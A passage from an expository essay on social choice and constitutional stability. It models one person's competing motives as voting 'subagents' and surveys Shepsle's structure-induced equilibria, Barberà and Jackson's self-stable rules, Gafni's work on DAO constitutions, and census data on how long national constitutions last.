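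Cox and McCubbins also report a common complaint that such costs can explain anything, since one can always call them high when a policy lasts and low when it changes. Ruth's costs may well be low, because Work can reopen the plan as soon as Ruth thinks about her chapter, while a legislator who wants a new majority has to find allies and negotiate with them.

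## How fixed procedures stop majority cycles

Ruth could also protect her plan by limiting what her subagents may vote on, and this would work even if reopening the plan took no effort. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle modelled such limits in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979). In his model, a committee system divides the members into groups that prepare proposals, and a jurisdictional arrangement assigns subjects to those groups. An amendment control rule sets how far the whole assembly may alter a committee's proposal. The terms come from legislatures, but Shepsle meant them to apply to many kinds of organisation.

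### One question at a time

Each plan in the earlier example pairs weekly hours of late work with weekly hours of late evenings out. Health's ideal is (0,0), Work's is (6,2) and Company's is (2,6). If each activity has its own jurisdiction, any proposal or amendment can change only one of the two numbers.

The subagents want 0, 6 and 2 hours of late work, and Company's 2 wins because it is the middle figure. They want 0, 2 and 6 hours for late evenings, so Work's 2 wins for the same reason. Two votes therefore take Ruth to (2,2) from any starting plan.

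Work and Company would both still prefer (3,3), but the procedure forbids changing both numbers at once. They can't get there in steps either. Company votes against moving from (2,2) to (3,2) because (3,2) is farther from its ideal (4.12 versus 4.00), and Work votes against moving to (2,3) for the same reason.

Let W(x) be the set of plans that some majority prefers to plan x, and let F(x) be the set of plans that the procedure allows to reach a final vote against x. Plan x is a structure-induced equilibrium if no plan belongs to both sets. If W(x) is empty, x beats or ties every other plan, so it is an equilibrium under any procedure. When x is (2,2), W(x) contains (3,3) and many other plans, but F(x) contains none of them.

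Shepsle showed that structure-induced equilibria exist under fairly general conditions. In a simplified version of his result, at least one plan is such an equilibrium if the following conditions hold. The number of voters is odd, each jurisdiction covers one dimension, and amendments must stay within the jurisdiction. Each dimension can take any value between fixed limits, whatever the values of the others. Preferences are continuous, and each voter prefers any mixture of two different plans to the worse of the two.

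If every quantity except one is fixed, the voters' preferences over the remaining quantity fit along a line, so the median voter's favourite value wins. This winning value changes continuously as the other quantities change. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a plan in which every quantity has its winning value, given the others. *Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces* (De Donder, Le Breton and Peluso, 2010) defines the equilibrium this way and credits Kramer (1972) with developing the idea independently. Committees that can block proposals only remove challenges to the plan, so it survives whoever sits on them.

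The outcome depends on how Ruth draws the jurisdictions, though. Suppose the subagents vote on the total number of late hours and on the difference between hours of late work and hours of evenings out. Work and Company both want a total of 8, so 8 wins. Work wants 4 more hours of late work, Company wants 4 more hours of evenings out, and Health wants equal hours of each, so equal hours win. The plan is now (4,4), which has twice as many late hours as before, although no subagent has changed its aims.

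### Gatekeepers

A committee may also keep a question off the agenda. Shepsle and Weingast, in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987), count it as common ground among scholars that committees are gatekeepers in their own jurisdictions. The table shows what happens to Ruth's weekly hours of late work if Work alone is the committee for them:

| Current hours | Anyone may propose | Only Work may propose, others may amend | Only Work may propose, nobody may amend |
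|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | just under 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

When the current figure is 5 hours, Work makes no proposal, because any proposal would let the others amend the figure to 2. It can protect any figure between 2 and 10 this way, since 2 and 10 are equally far from its ideal of 6. If nobody may amend, Work can also make take-it-or-leave-it offers. If the current figure is 0, Company accepts anything closer to its ideal of 2, so Work can get almost 4.

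Gatekeeping makes Ruth's plan more stable, but it also preserves many amounts of late work that Health and Company both want to lower. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, distinguish an equilibrium's ability to keep a group where it is from its ability to draw the group there. Eight hours of late work can only keep Ruth in place. She will stay at 8 if she starts there, but nothing would bring her to 8 from 2.

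Company may accept this if it has the same power over evenings out. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* lists such reciprocal deference among the accepted facts about committees. Health gains nothing from the exchange unless it has its own jurisdiction.

### Why a rule does better than a deal

Work and Company might try to reach (3,3) by trading votes. Company would first vote to raise late work to 3 hours, and Work would then vote to raise late evenings to 3. But the second vote would move the plan farther from Work's ideal, from 3.00 away at (3,2) to 3.16 away at (3,3). Work therefore has no reason to keep its promise, and if Company foresees this, it won't cast the first vote.

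Shepsle and Weingast argued in 1981 that legislatures are stable because their rules restrict vote trading by keeping some alternatives from being voted on against each other. They were replying to the economist Gordon Tullock, who had asked why legislatures are so stable when the theory of majority rule suggests that they shouldn't be. They rejected vote trading itself as the explanation because a legislature has no court in which a cheated member can sue.

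A rule also takes less effort than contracts. Members would have to negotiate a new contract with each new set of partners and provide for everything that might go wrong. A rule applies to everyone without further negotiation, and it can include a clause for exceptional cases. Congress, for example, can suspend its rules by a special majority. Shepsle and Weingast observed that if an ordinary majority could do this, it would be the same as having no rule.

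Looking back in 2012, they distinguished preference cycles from voting cycles. Ruth's subagents have circular majority preferences under any procedure, but their votes cycle only if the procedure allows each comparison. A legislature that rarely reverses itself may therefore have members whose majority preferences form a cycle. Its voting record alone can't rule this out, because the members never voted on the comparisons that the procedure excluded.

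### What separate votes can cost

At least no other plan is closer than (2,2) to all three ideals. But with three dimensions, voting on each one separately can select a plan that everyone likes less than some other plan.

Suppose each subagent wants one extra hour on Friday for its own activity and none for the others. The ideals are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). On each dimension, two of the three subagents want 0, so voting on the activities separately gives (0,0,0), which is 1 away from every ideal. If each activity got 20 minutes, the plan would be (1/3,1/3,1/3), and its distance from each ideal would be

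√((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) ≈ 0.82

All three subagents would prefer this package. They can't adopt it because each part of it loses when they vote on that part alone.

If Ruth allowed packages, the cycle would return. Two subagents could vote to give themselves half an hour each, which would put each of them 0.71 from its ideal. The third would get nothing, but it could then offer one of them a better deal.

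Ruth could instead allow packages that change several jurisdictions only when all three subagents agree. The 20-minute package would then pass, and the third subagent would block the half-hour deal. A two-thirds requirement wouldn't be enough, because two of her three subagents could meet it, and two is already an ordinary majority.

But unanimity would bring back the problems of vetoes. Company could refuse the equal package and hold out for 30 minutes, leaving 15 each for Work and Health. They would then be 0.94 from their ideals, which is still closer than the distance of 1 if the talks fail, so they might give in.

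### When the conditions do not hold

The political scientist Douglas Dion later gave counterexamples in which structure-induced equilibria disappear when the model's assumptions are weakened. Ruth's case shows why jurisdictions need to be one-dimensional. If a single committee of all three subagents handles both late work and late evenings, it can propose (3,3) against (2,2), and the majority cycle returns.

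One repair is to give the committee a chairman who, for each vote, chooses a line through the current plan and requires the outcome to lie on it. Fain models this arrangement in a dissertation, *The Existence of Institutional Equilibria and the Possibility of Manipulation*. The subagents again have a median along any such line, and Fain finds that equilibria always exist in the settings considered. But the outcome depends on which line the chairman chooses. From (2,2), a line through (3,3) would lead to (4,4), while a line that varies only late work would leave the plan unchanged.

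Weingast, in *Shepsle and Weingast Corpus, Including Three Unpublished Papers from 1980-1981*, recalls that people once doubted whether these equilibria existed, and he considers the question settled. Dion's counterexamples are compatible with this, because whether an equilibrium exists depends on the particular rules and preferences. For the same reason, Ruth can't assume that every division into domains will bring stability.

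Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay raised a difficulty about preferences that link the dimensions. Suppose the amount of late work Health can tolerate depends on how many late evenings Ruth has. Health then can't judge a proposal about work without predicting the vote on evenings. A gatekeeper has the same problem, because opening one question may change what the others want in a different jurisdiction.

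Suppose Ruth is considering a desk in town and a membership at a nearby pool. Every subagent values having both at 2, neither at 0, and only one at −1, because the trip is hardly worth making for just one. If they vote on each question with the other answer fixed, "neither" is stable, because every subagent prefers it to having only the desk or only the pool. "Both" is also stable, and every subagent prefers it to "neither", but separate votes won't move Ruth from "neither" to "both".

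Voting in a known order would solve this if the subagents looked ahead. They would take the desk first, foreseeing that they would then want the pool. De Donder and colleagues find a similar difference for quantities that vary continuously. When voters have different ideals and also make different trade-offs between the dimensions, separate votes can have several equilibria, including some that voting in sequence would not produce in any order. If the voters differ only in their ideals, both methods lead to the same single equilibrium.

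### Votes on the procedure

Even when an equilibrium exists, some majority would prefer another plan, so it may try to change the procedure. Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, made this the best-known objection to institutional explanations of stability. As Cox and McCubbins describe his argument, people can foresee which policies a procedure will produce, so their disagreements about policy become disagreements about procedure.

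Ruth's subagents might compare these procedures, with distances from each subagent's ideal:

| Procedure | Resulting plan | Health | Work | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on each activity | (2,2) | 2.83 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Vote on the total and the difference | (4,4) | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Work sets late work, up to 5 hours, and Health sets late evenings | (5,0) | 5.00 | 2.24 | 6.71 |

Work and Company would replace the first procedure with the one that leads to (4,4). Health and Work would replace that one with the procedure that leads to (5,0), and Health and Company would then vote to return to (2,2), so the majorities would cycle among procedures instead of plans. Riker called institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants", though he still thought they were worth studying.

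Shepsle and Weingast gave several answers in 1981. Legislatures usually require more than a simple majority to change their rules, and those in control may punish members who try to change them and fail. In the theorems about cycles, members face no such risk when they make proposals. Assemblies also tend to compare any new arrangement with the existing one before adopting it. That comparison would have prevented the earlier series of votes that took Ruth from (2,2) to (7,7). It limits what can happen at one meeting, but the next meeting starts from whatever the last one adopted.

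In 1986, Shepsle questioned whether people can predict the results of a new procedure well enough for Riker's argument to work. Cox and McCubbins explain that legislators know what the current rules produce but can only guess about untried ones. Suppose Company proposes a new procedure that is equally likely to produce (4,4) or Company's own ideal, (2,6). The outcome would be 4.24 from Work's ideal on average, compared with 4.00 now, so Work votes with Health to keep the old procedure. Work would support the change only if it put the chance of (4,4) above about 59%. This reply is strongest for untried procedures, so it would weaken once Ruth's subagents had spent a few Sundays under each one and knew what to expect.

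Cox and McCubbins look outside the legislature, to the political party. When they wrote in 1993, the Democrats in the American House of Representatives met as a caucus whose decisions on the Speaker and committee posts bound all its members. An expelled member would lose committee seniority and might lose the party's nomination at the next election. So even a member who could gain from joining a new majority on one issue might decide against it. The caucus had no equally explicit rule about the House's procedures, so Cox and McCubbins had to infer that the same discipline protected those procedures.

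A British prime minister can similarly raise the stakes of a single vote by making it a vote of confidence, which brings down the government if it loses. In July 1993, some of John Major's own backbenchers helped to defeat his government over the Maastricht Treaty on European union. When he made the matter a vote of confidence, they backed him and the measure passed. Ainslie's personal rules also work by putting more at stake than the choice at hand.

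These replies suggest that procedures won't change often, but they don't guarantee that a procedure will last. Fiorina and Shepsle point out that losers can introduce new options, redefine the question or take the decision somewhere else. Shepsle's *The Rules of the Game* (2016) discusses an alternative view that responds to Riker's concerns by treating a procedure as part of a wider equilibrium, so that it restrains people only if they have reason to keep following it.

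### Giving each subagent a domain

Ruth could apply the idea of jurisdictions by putting Work in charge of late work and Company in charge of late evenings. But if each could set its own hours without a vote, each would choose 6. The resulting plan, (6,6), is 8.49 from Health's ideal, compared with 2.83 for (2,2). Work and Company would each be 4.00 from their ideals under either plan, so full control would hurt Health without helping anyone. In Shepsle's model the whole assembly limits what its committees can do, and Health would need similar protection. Shepsle and Michael Laver later extended the approach to parliamentary institutions. A coalition government faces a similar question when it decides how freely each party may run its ministries.

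The domains also need clear boundaries. Otherwise, Work and Company will argue about a dinner with Ruth's editor, just as they would about the birthday on a Thursday. Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, note that people reinterpret and break rules as well as revise them, and ask whether rules are too unstable to serve as a foundation for studying institutions. Ruth could let someone like Hadfield and Weingast's judge decide which domain a proposal belongs to.

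If Ruth puts linked decisions in separate domains, she may get stuck without the desk and the pool, but if she puts them in the same domain, majority cycles can start again inside it. Separate domains suit decisions that have little effect on one another. Her decisions about late work and late evenings do affect each other, because both reduce her sleep.

Finally, Work controls the late nights and Company controls the evenings, so either could ignore the result of a vote. If both did, the plan would be (6,6), which is no worse for either than (2,2). The threat of a general breakdown therefore gives neither a reason to obey the procedure that leads to (2,2).

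Voting on the total and the difference gives them a better reason to obey. At (4,4), each is 2.83 from its ideal, compared with 4.00 after a breakdown. If Work alone broke the rule by raising late work to 6 hours, it would be 2.00 away for one week, a gain of 0.83, but would lose 1.17 in every later week. Obeying is therefore worthwhile if Work values next week at least about 41% as much as this week. Health would be worse off at (4,4) than at (2,2), but better off than at (6,6). It may have to accept the extra late hours to get a procedure the other two will follow.

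## Rules that govern their own replacement

Even if Ruth's subagents obey every vote, they may vote to adopt a different procedure. A decision rule is self-stable if no vote to replace it would pass under that same rule. It is self-enforcing if nobody gains by breaking it. Neither property guarantees the other. If changing the rule takes Health's consent and Health always refuses, no vote will replace it, but Work can still ignore it at midnight. Conversely, all three subagents may follow the rule faithfully and then use it on Sunday to abolish it. If none of Ruth's procedures were self-stable, she could expect her subagents to replace one after another, as Riker's majorities do.

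### A takeover by three out of five

Suppose Ruth has two more subagents: Thrift, which watches her savings, and Family. The five vote on yes-or-no questions, such as whether to accept a job or an invitation. They don't know which questions will come up, so each thinks it is equally likely to want yes or no, whatever the others want. Every question matters equally, so each subagent judges a voting rule by how often it expects to get its way.

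Under majority rule, a subagent gets its way if at least two of the other four agree with it. Those four can vote in 16 equally likely ways. In one of them nobody agrees with it, and in four only one does. That leaves 11, so the subagent gets its way with probability 11/16.

Work, Company and Thrift now propose to decide everything by majority vote among themselves. Each would then need the agreement of only one of the other two, which raises its probability of getting its way to 3/4. Health and Family would get their way only by chance, half the time. The proposal passes by three votes to two.

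| Rule | Each subagent in power | Each of the others | Average number who get their way |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five vote | 11/16 | – | 3.44 |
| Three rule alone | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3.25 |
| One rules alone | 1 | 1/2 | 3.00 |

The takeover goes no further if subagents vote against any change that gains them nothing. Two of the three rulers could pass another change, but only if both gained from it. Any two subagents disagree half the time, and then only one can get its way, so under any rule their chances of getting their way add up to at most 3/2. Any two of the rulers already have that total, so no further change can benefit both.

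By the same reasoning, majority rule would be self-stable if Ruth had only Work, Health and Company, but this depends on every question mattering equally. Suppose half the questions are about nights and half about evenings. Work values getting its way at 3 on nights and 1 on evenings, Company at 1 on nights and 3 on evenings, and Health at 2 on both. For one question of each kind, majority rule is worth three quarters of 4, or 3, to each of the three. If Work decides about nights and Company about evenings, Work and Company each get 3½ and Health gets 2, so Work and Company vote for the change.

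If replacing the rule requires unanimity, Health and Family can block the takeover by three. Requiring four votes would also work in this example, because no rule can give four subagents an average of more than 11/16.

### Voters with equal votes

Barberà and Jackson (2004) introduced self-stability in *Choosing How to Choose*. In their model, each voter has one vote, and a rule is a number *s* such that a proposal passes if at least *s* voters support it. Each voter has some probability of supporting the next proposal, and these probabilities may differ. The voters choose the rule before they know the proposal. A rule *s* is self-stable if there is no other rule that at least *s* voters would prefer.

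If all the voters have the same probability of favouring change and their number is odd, majority rule is the only self-stable rule. This is true even if each voter favours change only one time in a hundred. A voter who imagines the group splitting three to two should expect to be among the three, whichever side that is. She therefore wants the larger side to win, which a higher threshold could prevent.

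Voters who differ in how likely they are to favour change may have no self-stable rule. Barberà and Jackson give an example with five voters. Three of them favour change with probability 1/2, the fourth with probability 3/8 and the fifth with probability 3/16. If a proposal needs three votes to pass, the first three voters prefer a threshold of two and have enough votes to adopt it. Once the threshold is two, the other two voters have enough votes to raise it back to three. Every other threshold also loses to some alternative.

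But the instability in this example is slight. Lowering the threshold from three to two raises each of the first three voters' chances of getting their way by only 1/512. Raising it again is worth about 0.11 to the fourth voter and 0.25 to the fifth. If voting on the rules took even a little effort, majority rule would probably stay in place.

### A separate rule for amendments

Barberà and Jackson call it "dangerously simplistic" to use one rule both for ordinary business and for changing the rule. They therefore consider constitutions that require *s* votes to pass an ordinary proposal and *S* votes to replace *s*. Such a constitution is self-stable if fewer than *S* voters prefer any given alternative to *s*.

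Their model always has a self-stable constitution, because majority rule with unanimity for amendments is self-stable whatever the voters' probabilities are. Majority rule satisfies the greatest number of voters on average, so no alternative can make every voter better off, and at least one voter will block any change.

A two-thirds requirement for changing the voting rule is less reliable. Suppose 16 voters need nine votes to pass a proposal. Five of them almost always oppose change and eleven almost always favour it. When a proposal has exactly six supporters, they are almost certainly all from the eleven, so each of the eleven is more likely than not to be among them. The eleven would therefore prefer a threshold of six votes, and since they make up just over two thirds of the group, they can adopt it.

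The amendment rule can also make change too easy. Until 2000, California required a two-thirds vote for certain school bonds and taxes, but a simple majority of voters could change that requirement. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% and passed with 53.4% of the vote.

Ruth's unanimity rule must therefore also apply to changes to the rule itself. If three subagents could vote to lower the amendment threshold to three, they could take over at the next vote. Unanimity also protects whatever rule is in force. If Work, Company and Thrift took power first and then required unanimity for amendments, Health and Family could never regain power by voting. Elster's complaint that constitutions bind other people would then apply, because three subagents would be binding the other two.

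### Rules that would choose themselves

Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, sets a harder test, called self-selectivity. A rule passes if it would choose itself over rival rules when voters rank the rules by the outcomes each would produce.

Suppose the five subagents choose a holiday by counting first choices. Two want the coast. The other three each have a different favourite, but all rank the coast last. The coast wins with two votes. If the subagents then count first choices to decide between keeping this rule and adopting one that would choose a different holiday, the other rule wins by three votes to two.

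Koray considers rules that treat all options alike and adopt any option that everyone ranks first. He proves that, with three or more options, such a rule always chooses itself over rival rules only if it is a dictatorship. A dictator gets her favourite outcome under her own rule, so she has no reason to choose another. *Self-selective social choice functions*, a later paper by Koray and Slinko, relaxes this result by excluding inefficient rules from the set of rivals.

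Barberà and Jackson avoid Koray's conclusion partly because they require only that a rule already in force survive a vote to replace it, not that it be chosen from among all possible rules. Their voters also don't know what they will want later. But Barberà and Jackson consider only rules that give everyone an equal vote, which excludes takeovers like the one by Work, Company and Thrift.

### When voters can propose unequal power

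Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, removes that restriction. His voters face yes-or-no questions and share a belief about how likely each pattern of support is. Each voter supports a new rule if they would get their way more often under it, and the old rule decides whether the change passes. He was thinking mainly of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which vote using software on a blockchain.

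According to Gafni, Barberà and Jackson found that majority rule is the only stable rule when the same rule governs amendments. He omits their condition that all voters have the same probability of favouring change, and their example of five voters shows that the claim is false without it. The omission doesn't weaken his comparison, because he then considers voters who are all equally likely to want yes or no. For an odd number of such voters, he also finds that majority rule is the only stable rule if everyone must have an equal vote and indifferent voters oppose change.

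The result is very different when voters may propose rules that treat people unequally and indifferent voters may support a change. Gafni proves that only a dictatorship is then sure to survive, among rules under which extra support never defeats a proposal and a unanimous vote always prevails.

The proof uses groups that can pass a proposal but could not do so if they lost any member. Take the largest such group under the existing rule. With majority rule among five, it could be Work, Company and Thrift. Then:

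1. Remove Work. The rest of the group, Company and Thrift, can't pass a proposal. Add outsiders until adding one more would let the group win. Under majority rule there is no room for any, so the group remains Company and Thrift.
2. Put Work back and remove Company instead. This gives another losing group, Work and Thrift.
3. Propose a rule that is the same as the old one, except that each of these two groups can now pass a proposal.

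Thrift belongs to both groups, so its chance of getting its way rises from 22/32 to 24/32. Work gains when it and Thrift are the only supporters of a proposal, but loses when Company and Thrift are the only supporters. These cases are equally likely, so Work's chance doesn't change, and neither does Company's. If Work and Company nevertheless vote for the new rule, it passes with three votes.

The same construction defeats any rule whose largest such group has two or more members. If every such group has only one member, as when either Work or Health can approve a proposal alone, one of them can approve its own dictatorship. A dictator already gets its way every time, so it would lose from any change.

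The theorem shows that every rule except dictatorship can be voted out, but not that a series of votes will end in dictatorship. It also relies on indifferent voters sometimes supporting a change. Gafni allows this because every way of breaking ties may occur eventually. Majority rule among five subagents can be voted out without such support, since three of them gain from taking power. But the rule of those three can be voted out only if at least one of them votes for a change that doesn't benefit it.

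Gafni cites studies of real DAOs that found power highly concentrated. In four large ones, the three or four biggest holders could decide almost every vote if they agreed. These findings are consistent with his theory but don't test it, because his model leaves out vote buying, which is possible in DAOs.

### Which rules survive any shared belief

More rules survive if indifferent voters keep the existing one. Gafni asks which of them would last whatever belief the voters share, and finds exactly these:

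- One voter decides alone.
- Any two of three particular voters decide.
- One voter has a veto but needs the support of at least one partner from a fixed list.

In each case, a group of at most two is enough to pass a proposal. When the two agree, they already get their way, whether they want to pass a proposal or block it. Any other rule could help one of them only when they disagree, and it would then hurt the other, so they would never both vote for it.

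A group of three doesn't have this protection. Suppose a proposal passes only if all three subagents, Work, Company and Thrift, support it, and they expect exactly two of them to support each proposal, with each pair equally likely. Every proposal then fails, so each subagent gets its way only when it is the one opposed, which is a third of the time. If two votes were enough, each would get its way two thirds of the time, so all three vote to change the rule.

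Azrieli and Kim (2016), in *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules*, also conclude that few rules are self-stable when some votes may count for more than others. Gafni notes that they arrived at the same rules as he did, despite different assumptions about beliefs and about which alternatives voters could propose. In *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025), voters want power for its own sake. Gafni reports that, with some further conditions, dictatorships are the only weighted rules that are stable in that setting.

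The veto rule is surprisingly hard to replace. Suppose Work has a veto and needs any one of the other four to agree. If all five are equally likely to want yes or no, Work gets its way with probability 31/32 and each of the others with probability 17/32. The only other weighted rule at least as good for Work is one that makes it dictator. Work needs a partner to adopt that rule, but each of the others would refuse because its own probability would fall by 1/32, to 16/32. The veto rule survives even if indifferent voters may support a change.

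These discouraging results for wide participation assume that voters only want to win. In an extension, Gafni lets them also care about making correct decisions. A larger committee makes fewer mistakes if each member is right more often than not, so members then have a reason to share power. With some settings of the model, a dictatorship, a small group and a committee of more than 200 are all stable, and the starting point determines which one the voters reach. This probably helps Ruth less than it would help a jury, because her subagents mostly disagree about what they want.

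### Rules kept for fear of the next one

The voters described so far consider only the next rule. Voters who look further ahead may reject a change they would like because of the later changes it would lead to.

Gafni examined every weighted rule for five voters who are equally likely to want yes or no. Of the 1,683 rules, 80 last when voters consider only the next change and indifferent voters oppose that change. Another 86 last if voters look ahead. Under one of these, one voter, Work, would have two votes and the others one each, and a proposal would need four of the six votes. Work would get its way 81.25% of the time and each of the others 62.5%.

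Health, Company, Thrift and Family have enough votes between them to replace the current rule with ordinary majority rule, which would raise each of them to 68.75%. But any three subagents could then take over, leaving at least one of the four with 50%. The change needs all four votes, so it fails if a subagent that would be left with 50% foresees this.

This example illustrates both conclusions of *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012). An arrangement can be stable because the alternatives that powerful groups prefer are unstable, and people may resist an improvement because of the further changes it would bring. In the example, majority rule would raise the average number of subagents who get their way from 3.31 to 3.44, but the subagents keep the worse rule because majority rule wouldn't last.

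Fear is a weaker deterrent when nobody knows who would lose. Suppose each of the four thinks that any three of the five are equally likely to take power. Each then expects a 65% chance of getting its way (3/5 × 75% + 2/5 × 50%), compared with 62.5% under the present rule, so all four might take the risk. This gamble doesn't arise in Gafni's model, where they compare the present rule with a definite outcome.

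Looking ahead doesn't protect majority rule itself, either, because three of the five can move directly to ruling alone and know that this arrangement will last. Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that the possible changes don't form a cycle, so they don't answer Riker's objection.

### How ordinary votes can get round a higher rule

Gafni's results are more encouraging when changing the voting rule requires unanimity. If indifferent voters oppose change, majority rule among an odd number of voters stays in place whatever belief the voters share. So does any other weighted rule under which reversing every vote would reverse the outcome.

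A rule for ordinary decisions won't last if it makes decisions too difficult, even when changing it requires unanimous consent. Suppose all five of Ruth's subagents must consent to everything, including changes to the rules. Work and Company form one bloc, Health and Family another, and Thrift a third. They expect exactly two blocs to support each proposal, with each pair equally likely. All five would then expect to get their way more often if two blocs were enough to pass a proposal, so they would unanimously agree to give up their vetoes.

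Gafni himself has reservations about separate amendment rules. He argues that unless the designers take care, the power to decide on budgets, appointments and emergencies can turn the higher rule into a "dead letter". For example, Ruth's constitution might give Health control of her mornings and let nobody change this without Health's consent. Work, Company and Thrift could still cancel her pool membership by an ordinary vote on spending, which would leave Health in control of her mornings but without a place for her to swim.

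The three could even take over without changing the budget, by agreeing to vote among themselves before each question and then all support whichever side won. Since they are a majority of the five, each would get its way three quarters of the time, as it would if the three formally ruled alone. Health and Family couldn't use their veto over amendments to stop this, because nobody would have proposed an amendment.

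Unlike a formal takeover, this informal one lasts only as long as the three keep their agreement. Suppose Work loses the private vote on a question but knows that Health and Family agree with it. If Work votes with them, it gets its way and gains 1. If the agreement then collapses, Work's chance of getting its way on each later question falls from 3/4 to 11/16, a loss of 1/16. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile only if Work values the next question at least 16/17, or about 94%, as much as the present one.

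Company and Thrift can make the agreement easier to keep by threatening to replace Work with Health. Work's chance would then fall to 1/2, and it would keep the agreement if it valued the next question at least 80% as much as the present one. Requiring unanimity for amendments therefore protects Health and Family best when the other three are impatient or don't trust one another.

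## How long real constitutions have held

A rule that is hard to amend protects Health and Family, but national constitutions that are hard to amend have tended not to last long. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) estimate that a constitution has a 70% chance of lasting fifty years if it is fairly easy to amend, and a 13% chance if it is fairly hard to amend.

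### A census since 1789

These estimates come from Elkins and colleagues' census of the 792 constitutions that independent states, excluding the United Kingdom, adopted between 1789 and 2006. Governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. A change counts as an amendment if politicians follow the constitution's amendment procedure, and as a replacement if they don't. By this test, the American constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation, because its framers ignored the Articles' amendment procedure.

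The average constitution lasted 17 years. About 7% ended within two years, half had ended by 18 years, and only 19% were expected to last 50. Regional averages ranged from 10 years in Africa and 12 in Latin America to 32 in Western Europe. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton later estimated the median lifespan at 19 years in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009).

The lifespan estimates come from a survival model, which includes constitutions still in force by estimating the risk that a constitution will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. If that risk never changed and half of all constitutions ended by age 18, about 15% would reach 50. The actual share is higher because the risk falls later in a constitution's life. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (I-CONnect, 2009) puts the peak risk at age 15.

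The falling risk fits the idea that citizens gradually learn what a constitution requires and come to expect one another to defend it. But the risk could fall even if no constitution grew stronger. Suppose half of all constitutions have a 10% chance of ending each year and the other half have a 1% chance. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After twenty years, most of the fragile ones have ended, and the average risk among the survivors is about 2.2%.

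Elkins and colleagues also found that the average lifespan of constitutions fell from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 years since. Jones (*Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, 2025) describes the opposite trend in several regions. For example, France's 13 constitutions before 1945 averaged about 12 years, and its two since then almost 40. Both findings could be right, because Jones leaves out Africa and Asia, where many states became independent after 1945.

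The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!* announced in April 2026 that the census now runs to the end of 2025. The update adds 74 amendments and four new constitutions, but the announcement gives no new estimate of lifespan. Rulers already in power were behind all four constitutions. Military coup leaders introduced Gabon's (2024) and Guinea's (2025), and a president who had suspended parliament introduced Tunisia's (2022). Togo's (2024) moved executive power to a post without a term limit, which the sitting president then took. According to ConstitutionNet's *A Year in Constitution-Building*, many countries tried to replace their constitutions in 2025, but only Guinea adopted a new one.

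### What helps a constitution survive

Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements to a chief executive who wants more power than the constitution allows. He can try to amend it, ask a court to reinterpret it, or throw it out. In 1937, Getúlio Vargas was barred from running for re-election in 1938, so he declared Brazil's three-year-old constitution void. In the 1990s, presidents of Brazil and Argentina faced similar bans but obtained amendments, and their constitutions survived.

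This explains why flexible constitutions last longer, but it also shows that a constitution can survive because its limits were loosened. The definition of replacement adds to the effect because it excludes any change made through the amendment procedure, even a thorough rewrite of the kind South Korea has made several times.

A country that copies a flexible amendment procedure also can't expect to gain the whole difference between 13% and 70%. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton later found that the procedure predicts constitutional change less well than a country's "amendment culture", which they measured by how often it had amended its previous constitution.

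With these reservations, the evidence favours penalties and exceptions over locks. An executive facing a war or an economic crisis is like the agent whose early option turns out to be worth 14. If he has no lawful way to respond, he may discard the whole constitution.

Constitutions ratified by referendum or by an elected convention tended to last longer in democracies, but not in dictatorships. This fits the idea that citizens defend rules more readily when they helped adopt them. But countries whose citizens already agree on a lot may be more willing to hold such votes, and their constitutions might have lasted anyway.

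Constitutions also lasted longer where courts could review laws. Elkins and colleagues included judicial review as a measure of flexibility, because judges can adapt an old text to new circumstances. They don't treat the finding as evidence that courts restrain governments.

### Rights with organised defenders

A constitution can last for decades while the government ignores the rights in it. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) tested whether including six political rights in a constitution changed how governments behaved. They distinguished rights that people exercise through organisations, such as forming a trade union or a political party, from rights that people exercise individually. They found evidence that governments respected organisational rights more when the constitution included them, but no such evidence for individual rights.

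Their explanation resembles Weingast's coordination game, in which nobody wants to resist alone. *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, from Summary, Judgment, adds that an organisation can assure people that others will join them. A union will defend the right to unionise because it needs that right to do its work, even though it doesn't exist to protect the constitution. Madison expected the branches of government to defend their powers for much the same reason. Ruth's Wednesdays would similarly be safer if she spent them with a choir that would ring to ask where she was.

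It is harder to show that writing the right down causes governments to respect it. A country with strong unions is more likely to put a right to unionise in its constitution, and its government has reason to respect that right with or without the clause. The contrast with individual rights is slight evidence that the clause matters, because if governments wrote down whatever they already intended to respect, written individual rights should appear effective too. But strong unions could still explain both the clause and the government's restraint.

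### Presidents at the end of their terms

Term limits are a good test of focal points, since everyone can see when a president's last term ends. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) followed 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay in power. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did.

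None of them simply ignored the constitution. Two thirds of the attempts involved amending it, and some presidents tried more than one method:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | Failed in 40% of attempts |
| Install a successor the president can control | Failed in about two thirds |
| Delay the election | Failed in about a third |
| Have a court reinterpret the limit | Failed once |
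| Adopt a new constitution and start counting again | Never failed |

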